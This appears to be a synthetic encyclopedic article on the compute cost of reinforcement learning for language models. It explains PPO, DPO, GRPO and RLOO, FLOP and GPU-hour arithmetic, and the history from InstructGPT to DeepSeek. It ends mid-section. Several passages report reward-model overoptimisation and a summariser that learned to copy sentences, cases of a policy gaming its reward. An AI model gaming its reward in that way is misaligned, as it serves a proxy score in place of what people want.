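# Reinforcement learning from reward in language model training: cost and efficiency

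## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and changing the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluent text. For some years it was a short final stage in training chatbots, but by late 2026 the makers of a few published models had spent more GPU time on it than on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns language. Its costs are unusual largely because the model has to write its own training data during training, and write new data as it changes.

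### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, through the network in batches. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues documents, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

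Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to example answers, written by people or by other models, which the network learns to imitate. The boundary between this stage and the one before is no longer clear. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on current practice, Lambert (2026) describes a "mid-training" phase that overlaps with SFT and already includes worked reasoning. He leaves open whether there are still any base models that were not trained on such reasoning.

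RL usually follows imitation training, which requires somebody to supply a good answer. RL requires only a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is much easier to obtain for many problems in mathematics and programming. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an agent in classical RL, as used for games and robots, starts from random behaviour and takes many actions, often with rewards along the way. A language model instead starts from its pretrained weights, and the usual set-up treats a whole answer as a single action with a single reward at the end. Starting from pretrained weights makes the method workable, because a randomly initialised network would almost never write a correct solution and earn a reward to learn from.

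### One step of reinforcement learning

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and one complete attempt at a task a rollout. A training run repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this step. The system draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates several answers to each, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities so that the answers differ. A program can score an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing the final result with the known one, and can score code by running tests. Where no such check exists, a reward model trained on human comparisons predicts which answer people would prefer. The system converts the scores into advantages, updates the policy's weights, and copies the new weights to the machines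 that generate text for the next step.

An advantage is the score minus a baseline. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to one problem and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. Taking that average as the baseline, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. The update then works token by token. For each token in an answer, calculus gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and the opposite way if it is negative, by an amount proportional to its size. Written as a formula, this is the basic policy gradient:

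∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here θ is the weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns. The term π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the policy's probability of choosing token aₜ given the text so far, sₜ, and Aₜ is the advantage. The sum runs over the tokens of an answer, and E is the average over answers the policy generates. The update is θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is a small step size.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient the same on average, as Lambert shows, but makes it less noisy. The PPO algorithm, long the standard choice, trains a second large network to predict the baseline, while GRPO uses the group's average reward, much as in the example above.

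Two features of the formula make reinforcement learning compute-intensive. First, the average runs over answers from the current policy, so every update makes the existing rollouts slightly out of date, whereas pretraining and SFT use fixed data. Second, the training signal is noisy. In the simplest algorithms, all 8,000 tokens of an answer share one advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing to the result, so it takes many answers to find the useful differences. If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and the GPU time used on them doesn't change the model.

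### FLOP, GPU-hours and money

The literature measures cost in FLOPs, GPU-hours or money, and the same run can look quite different depending on the unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for an hour, whether or not it is computing. The cost in money is what the developer pays for those GPU-hours.

The FLOP count comes from a rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Passing one token forward through a network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how the error depends on each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer (*CWM*,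 2025, appendix). Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token. Many recent models route each token through a small part of the network, so N should count only the active parameters. For example, the model in the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for any one token.

The rule omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because they trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, but it begins to matter for long RL answers. For a network of standard proportions with an internal width of 4,096, the formula in *CWM* implies that it adds about 16% to the rule's estimate at 8,000 tokens and about 65% at 32,000.

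Getting from FLOP to hours requires a figure for utilisation, the share of a processor's peak speed that a job achieves:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly price gives the cost in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026) use this calculation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They take a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is that of Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips at 16-bit precision, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and SFT, and of 5 to 20% for RL. In the appendix they give a lower RL range, 1 to 10%, and they don't explain the discrepancy. With either range, the same amount of arithmetic takes more hours in RL than in pretraining, so RL's share of a model's GPU-hours is larger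 than its share of the FLOP.

GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure because different chips can do different amounts of computing in an hour. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the resources used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Besides the H100 hours, they list about 4.9 million hours on AMD processors, which produced synthetic training data. They count these separately because the chips are not comparable in computing capability.

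### Why generation uses processors poorly

The low figure for RL comes mostly from generation. To produce one token, a GPU must move the model's weights from its memory to its arithmetic units. Ten billion weights at two bytes each take up 20 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives the H100 a memory bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second, so the transfer takes about 6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the token, 20 billion FLOP, would take about 20 microseconds at peak speed. A GPU that writes a single answer therefore runs at about 0.3% of its peak and spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. It cannot start the next token early, because that token depends on the current one. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, treat this sequential dependence as irreducible within each rollout,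 even when scoring or updates run in parallel.

Training avoids this problem because all the tokens of a finished text are known in advance, so the processor can work on thousands of them each time it reads the weights. Generation can get a similar benefit by producing many answers in parallel. On the figures above, it would take about 300 answers at once for the arithmetic to take as long as the memory reads. A similar calculation in *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 240 for one of Google's chips.

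Batches of that size are hard to sustain. For each answer in progress, the GPU stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the textbook's example, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the cache for one answer of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, and four such caches need as much memory as the model's weights. The GPU must also reread each answer's cache for every new token. Answers share only the part of the cache that covers their common prompt, so a larger batch does little to reduce the amount of cache read per answer.

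Answers also finish at different times, so the batch shrinks as the short ones finish, and utilisation falls. In *CTRL*, Yang, Li and Wen (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Half the answers ended within about 7,500 tokens, but 14% reached the limit. On H100 processors, they found that the matrix-arithmetic units were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during the update.

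The share of a step spent on generation depends heavily on the length of the answers. Yang and colleagues found that generation took 32% of the step when the model wrote short programs averaging 70 tokens, and between half and three quarters in their other runs. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72%. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on one workload and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning, and cite earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, more than 90%. All the figures in their survey are for systems that wait for the rollouts to finish before updating the model; newer systems generate and update at the same time.

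### A worked example

This example uses a hypothetical network with 10 billion active parameters. The reinforcement learning run lasts 1,000 steps. Each step uses 128 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and 8,000 tokens per answer, for a total of 16.4 million tokens. Each answer is used in one update. The calculation assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU, a price of $2 per GPU-hour, and utilisation of 5% for generation and 30% for updates and pretraining. For comparison, the last row shows pretraining the same network on 10 trillion tokens.

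| | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL: generation | 16.4 billion | 2N | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 5% | 1,840 | $3,700 |
| RL: updates | 16.4 billion | 6N | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 30% | 920 | $1,800 |
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 6N | 6.0 × 10²³ | 30% | 560,000 | $1.1 million |

Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic in the RL run and two thirds of the time. It would take about 460 such runs to match the pretraining in FLOP, but only about 200 in GPU-hours. By either measure, RL uses very little compute here compared with pretraining. That compute grows in direct proportion to the number of steps, prompts per step, answers per prompt and tokens per answer, so quadrupling all four multiplies it by 256.

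The result depends heavily on the weakest assumption, which is that generation runs at 5% utilisation. The 1,840 hours would become 9,200 at 1% utilisation and 460 at 20%. The example also leaves out the attention term, the scoring of answers, the transfer of new weights and the time processors spend waiting for one another. Many set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the original model to stop the policy drifting too far from it, and running each answer through that copy adds another 2N floating-point operations per token.

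The example can be checked against a real run, the RL training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to Morrison and colleagues, the trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, close to the number in the example. By the 2N and 6N rules, generating those tokens and training on them takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model's final post-training took 96,561 GPU-hours, which implies an overall utilisation of roughly 1.4%, compared with 13% for the example's RL run as a whole. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the hours include a shorter stage of preference training and the token count omits rollouts that the system generated and then discarded. Even so, the lower of Epoch AI's two ranges seems more realistic for a run of this kind. At 1.4% utilisation, the example would need about 26,000 GPU-hours instead of 2,760.

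According to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the team assigned 20 eight-GPU servers to generation and 8 to training, and the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the GPUs generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, compared with 130 to 220 for those doing the training, so a GPU can use a small share of its peak arithmetic capacity and still use a lot of electricity.

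The final RL run took 96,561 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the 1.12 million used to train and first fine-tune the shared base model. The RL figure excludes experiments and failed attempts, which took 91 to 93% of the computing used for RL across the Olmo 3 project.

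## 2017 to 2023: why training on reward looked too expensive for chatbots

RL used far less compute than pretraining in both the worked example and the final Olmo 3 run, but a few years earlier many researchers were trying to avoid it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, described training on human feedback by RL as "complex and often unstable", with "significant computational costs". Their alternative, DPO, soon led academic benchmarks. But the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with RL, as Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Researchers who called RL too expensive were objecting to several separate problems, and the amount of computation was one of the smaller ones.

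### Learning a reward from human comparisons

The original problem was the cost of human scoring. RL agents that played video games needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person score all of it, so they used a reward model's predictions instead.

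Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The reward model gives each clip a score r. The researchers assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to the Elo ratings in chess. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The agents learned most of the games and robot tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, and people judged less than 1% of the agents' experience.

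*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Teaching the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style took only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 labels and went less well. The model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. The researchers had not wanted the model to copy, but they noticed the problem too late because they were collecting labels while the model trained. They also found this arrangement hard to debug, because a fault in the labelling, the reward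 model or the RL stopped the whole process.

Their successors collected labels in batches and supervised the labellers closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons of summaries and trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Training the largest model with RL took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours of human work.

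Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to whatever customers asked of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then ran RL on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

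### How PPO works

All three language-model projects used PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and video games. The basic policy gradient allows only one update per batch of rollouts. Schulman and colleagues wanted several, which spreads the cost of generating it. Repeating the plain update often moves the policy much too far, so PPO limits what any one token can contribute. It compares the token's current probability with its probability under the weights θ_old that generated the rollout:

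ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) / π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_old)

The update then maximises

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit, and ε is often 0.2. If the policy chose a token with probability 0.10 and the advantage is positive, updates raise the probability until it reaches 0.12, where the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, updates lower the probability until it reaches 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only to movement in the intended direction. For example, if updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.07, the gradient can still raise it.

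Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit on policy updates, it was −0.39, worse than a random policy. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the results are of little use for estimating the cost of running PPO on a network with billions of parameters.

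The advantage in PPO comes from the critic, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. If the critic predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.3 after it, the token looks like a mistake worth −0.3. PPO usually combines that one-step change, δₜ, with the changes at later tokens:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V is the critic's prediction, rₜ is any reward that arrives at that token, and γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much later changes count. A good critic can therefore identify the token where an answer went wrong. Stiennon and colleagues made their critic as large as the policy. They gave it separate weights because training the critic through shared weights could damage the policy early in the run.

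Language models need one more restraint. Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still take the policy a long way from fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and π_ref a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model that RL starts from. The penalty grows as the policy makes an answer more likely than the reference model does. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data.

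### Memory for four networks

PPO in this form uses four networks. It trains the policy and the critic, and keeps the reward model and the reference model fixed.

In the usual mixed-precision set-up, a trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory. The 16-bit weight takes 2 and its gradient another 2. A more precise 32-bit copy of the weight takes 4, and the Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each parameter, which take 8. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes of its weight. For four networks of equal size, the sums are:

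Fine-tuning: 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for 7 billion parameters

PPO: 16 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 36 bytes per parameter, or 252 GB for 7 billion parameters

These totals leave out the KV cache for generation and the activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Even without them, fine-tuning needs at least two 80 GB GPUs and PPO at least four. A university group with two such GPUs could fine-tune a model of this size across both, but could not run PPO on it without techniques to save memory. Two more GPUs made little difference to a company that had just pretrained the model on a large cluster.

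The networks can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a critic and a reward model with 6 billion parameters each for every policy, including the one with 175 billion. By the same arithmetic, training that largest policy needed about 3,260 GB of memory, only 16% more than the 2,800 GB for fine-tuning it alone. Four networks of 175 billion parameters would have needed 6,300 GB. Later algorithms dropped the critic, and later training systems saved memory in other ways.

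### Generation, labels and unstable runs

Slow generation did add to training time, but Rafailov and colleagues gave no timings, and the answers of the period were short. Stiennon and colleagues asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues generated 256,000 answers capped at about 1,000 tokens each, so the whole run produced at most about 256 million tokens. The run in the previous section's worked example generates 64 times as many tokens.

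Human labels were a separate expense, and buying more GPUs didn't make people read faster or agree more often. When Ziegler and colleagues compared four continuations at a time for sentiment, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement with their labellers to 77%, though on pairs, where chance gives 50%. Reaching that level took written instructions, a shared chat room and a lot of researchers' time. They could not afford to collect an equivalent set of human-written summaries to test whether imitation would have done as well. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from their contractors' time by having them rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

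Any method that learns from preferences has these costs. DPO needs the same comparisons, so a developer who gives up RL still has to buy them or use someone else's.

Instability was a problem more specific to RL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds could end up at different distances from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public dialogue model that others had trained with PPO, and found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat an untuned base model. They attributed part of the problem to noisy gradients. A good baseline reduces the noise, but the critic that supplies it is hard to train. Failed runs also use GPU time, as the Olmo 3 project still found years later.

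Some of the instability came from a lack of know-how. Xu and colleagues tested PPO's components one at a time and found that the three most important were rescaling the advantages within each batch, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. None of these needs new hardware, though larger batches require more generation per update.

### Reward models that stop tracking preference

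A reward model only approximates what people want, and RL searches for answers that score highly on it, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less while the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

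Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran PPO against a proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

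R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the experiment (this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty). The score rises, peaks and falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and any training beyond that point makes the model worse by the gold standard.

As the proxy reward models grew, β fell while α hardly changed, so gold scores improved and peaked further from the starting model. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, penalising drift from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their artificial labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

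Because of overoptimisation, a developer with a fixed set of labels could not keep improving a model by running PPO for longer, as one can in pretraining by adding data and compute. Further progress required a better reward model, which usually required more labels.

### What InstructGPT cost

Ouyang and colleagues reported compute for their 175-billion-parameter models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

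| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO took 12 times as much compute as SFT, which may explain some of its reputation for being expensive, but it took very little compared with pretraining. Even the published figure of 60 petaflop/s-days overstates the compute used for RL. PPO alone had lowered the model's scores on several public language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in ordinary pretraining text, eight passages for every rollout. If each passage filled the model's 2,000-token window, the 6N rule gives about 50 petaflop/s-days for this text. Generating the rollouts, updating the policy on them and running them through the reference model adds about 6. Together these come to nearly the published 60, so most of the compute in the "RL" stage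 probably went to more pretraining.

These figures leave out the extra hours that slow generation adds, but those hours are few compared with pretraining. Generating 256 million tokens with a 175-billion-parameter model takes about 1 petaflop/s-day of arithmetic. Even if generation had run at 1% utilisation and pretraining at 30%, generation would have taken less than 1% of the processor time of pretraining. With the H100s and $2 price from the earlier example, the whole PPO stage would cost about $10,000 at 30% utilisation and about $60,000 at 5%.

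Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. By the 2N rule, the smaller model needs about 1/135 as much arithmetic per token. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

Not all of that is due to RL, because InstructGPT had also been through SFT, which alone was a clear improvement on GPT-3. PPO improved the results further. The test prompts came mostly from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more training of this kind was more cost-effective than a larger model. Their figures support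 this. A company that could afford to pretrain GPT-3 could easily afford PPO, but it also needed labellers and people who could make the runs work.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest substitute for RL is best-of-n sampling, which still uses a reward model but doesn't update the policy. The model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. This requires no critic and avoids the instability of RL training.

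Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 10 for 60,000. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the original model, and it gained more gold score than PPO for each unit of KL divergence. It can still overoptimise, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

The drawback is that the developer must pay to generate n answers for every question. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, best-of-16 generates 15 discarded tokens for each token the user reads, which takes about 5 × 10¹² extra FLOP. After roughly a billion tokens of answers, the extra computation would exceed that of the entire PPO stage. A popular chatbot would reach that point quickly, though a research group that needs only a few thousand good answers never would. Rafailov and colleagues found that gains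 on a dialogue task levelled off at 128 answers, and considered the method impractical for deployment even at moderate n.

A developer can instead do the extra sampling once, during training, by generating n answers to each training prompt and fine-tuning the model on the best ones. Practitioners usually call this rejection sampling, though some use that name for best-of-n itself. The update needs no more memory than SFT, and generation can run as a separate job beforehand. But the model trains only on the best answers, so it doesn't learn what to avoid from the others, which took just as much compute to generate.

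### Direct preference optimization

DPO removes both the generation and the separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as PPO, which is to find the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty for drifting:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward:

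π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, substituting the definition of π* turns the objective into −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* match, so the best policy is π*.

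The formula is useless as it stands, because nobody can add up all possible answers to get Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the probability that people prefer one answer to another, written entirely in terms of probabilities that the two language models can compute. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and making the observed choices as likely as possible gives the DPO loss:

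L = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

y_w is the answer that people preferred, and y_l is the one they rejected. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 50%. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and σ gives 53%. The gradient weights each pair by the remaining probability, here 47%, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence.

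DPO is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of answer pairs. The policy generates no text during training, which avoids the slow generation step of RL. The trained policy and a frozen reference model together need 18 bytes per parameter, or 126 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 252 GB for PPO. Since the answers never change, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, save them and remove the model from memory, which reduces the total to the 112 GB of plain fine-tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still lists simplicity and stability as DPO's main attractions.

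In the first experiments, DPO looked both better and cheaper than PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. But the models had at most 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues also could not find a PPO model that worked for dialogue, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute. The results showed that DPO could beat the kind of PPO training most researchers could run at the time.

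### PPO against DPO

Later comparisons that ran PPO more carefully reversed the earlier ranking and put it ahead of DPO. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better on all of them.

Xu and colleagues point out that the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers being compared, so it can fall while both become less likely and other answers become more likely. In their example, there are three possible answers. The reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the policy now writes the third answer 90% of the time. PPO cannot produce this policy, because its penalty for writing something the reference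 model never writes is infinite. The example is extreme, since real language models give every answer some probability. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained small networks with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was absent from the data.

PPO has some protection against this because it trains on answers that the policy generates. When the policy starts to favour an unusual answer, that answer appears in the rollouts, where the reward model scores it and the penalty applies. Some developers get part of the same benefit from iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers between rounds and a reward model labels them, but this brings back the reward model and much of the generation that DPO was meant to remove.

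DPO also overoptimises. It has no separate reward model, but the errors such a model would make remain in the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues had found for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the clearest measure of how much a developer gave up by choosing DPO, because it compares the two methods on the same starting models and preference data. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The two were about equal in general instruction following. A small group building a chatbot could reasonably decide that these differences were too small to justify twice the memory and a generation system.

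The case for RL was stronger in programming. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a 34-billion-parameter model on competition problems, and it solved 22.4% of them when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts per problem. AlphaCode, an earlier specialist model with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%. Xu and colleagues also note that RL needs no reward model where a true reward exists, as it does for programs that come with tests. This removes the need for human comparisons to train a reward model.

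## 2024 to January 2025: simpler algorithms, automatic checking and the first reasoning models

In 2024, developers learned to train without two of PPO's four networks. New algorithms replaced the critic with the average score of several answers to the same question. On tasks with a known right answer, an automatic check replaced the reward model. By January 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used RL on a large scale to train the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods and costs, but DeepSeek published a detailed account of both.

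### Replacing the critic with a group average

*DeepSeekMath* (DeepSeek, February 2024) proposes dropping the critic to save the memory and computation it uses. The critic is also hard to train because it must predict the reward at every token, but only the finished answer is scored. Long reasoning makes this prediction harder. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that a model that checks its own work may contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final result.

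DeepSeek's alternative is GRPO. The policy writes a group of G answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token of answer i receives the advantage Aᵢ. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and if four are correct, each gets +1. The rest of the update resembles PPO's and uses the same clipping, but GRPO puts the penalty for drifting from the reference model in the objective instead of in the reward.

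Removing the critic cuts the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model from 252 GB with PPO to 140 GB. However, each question needs a group of answers, which limits how many questions fit in a batch. In the *DeepSeekMath* run, the policy generated 64 answers per question, so a batch of 1,024 answers covered only 16 questions. The run raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

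DeepSeek later compared the two algorithms on MATH, using a model with 2.4 billion active parameters. The result depended on λ, the PPO setting that controls how much later changes in the critic's prediction count towards a token's advantage. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close with λ at 1.0. This is probably because the answers were long. With λ at 0.95, a change 100 tokens later counts for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the final reward affects the early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. With λ at 1.0, the reward counts in full at every token, and the critic only supplies a baseline. On this evidence, GRPO's advantage was mainly that it needed less memory, computing and tuning.

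### Leave-one-out REINFORCE

*Back to Basics*, also from February 2024, argues that PPO is unnecessarily complicated for a model that starts from pretrained weights. It uses REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, and treats the whole answer as one action. In its experiments on human feedback, this method beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the dataset and the starting model.

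A refinement called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, did better still. It compares each answer with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ

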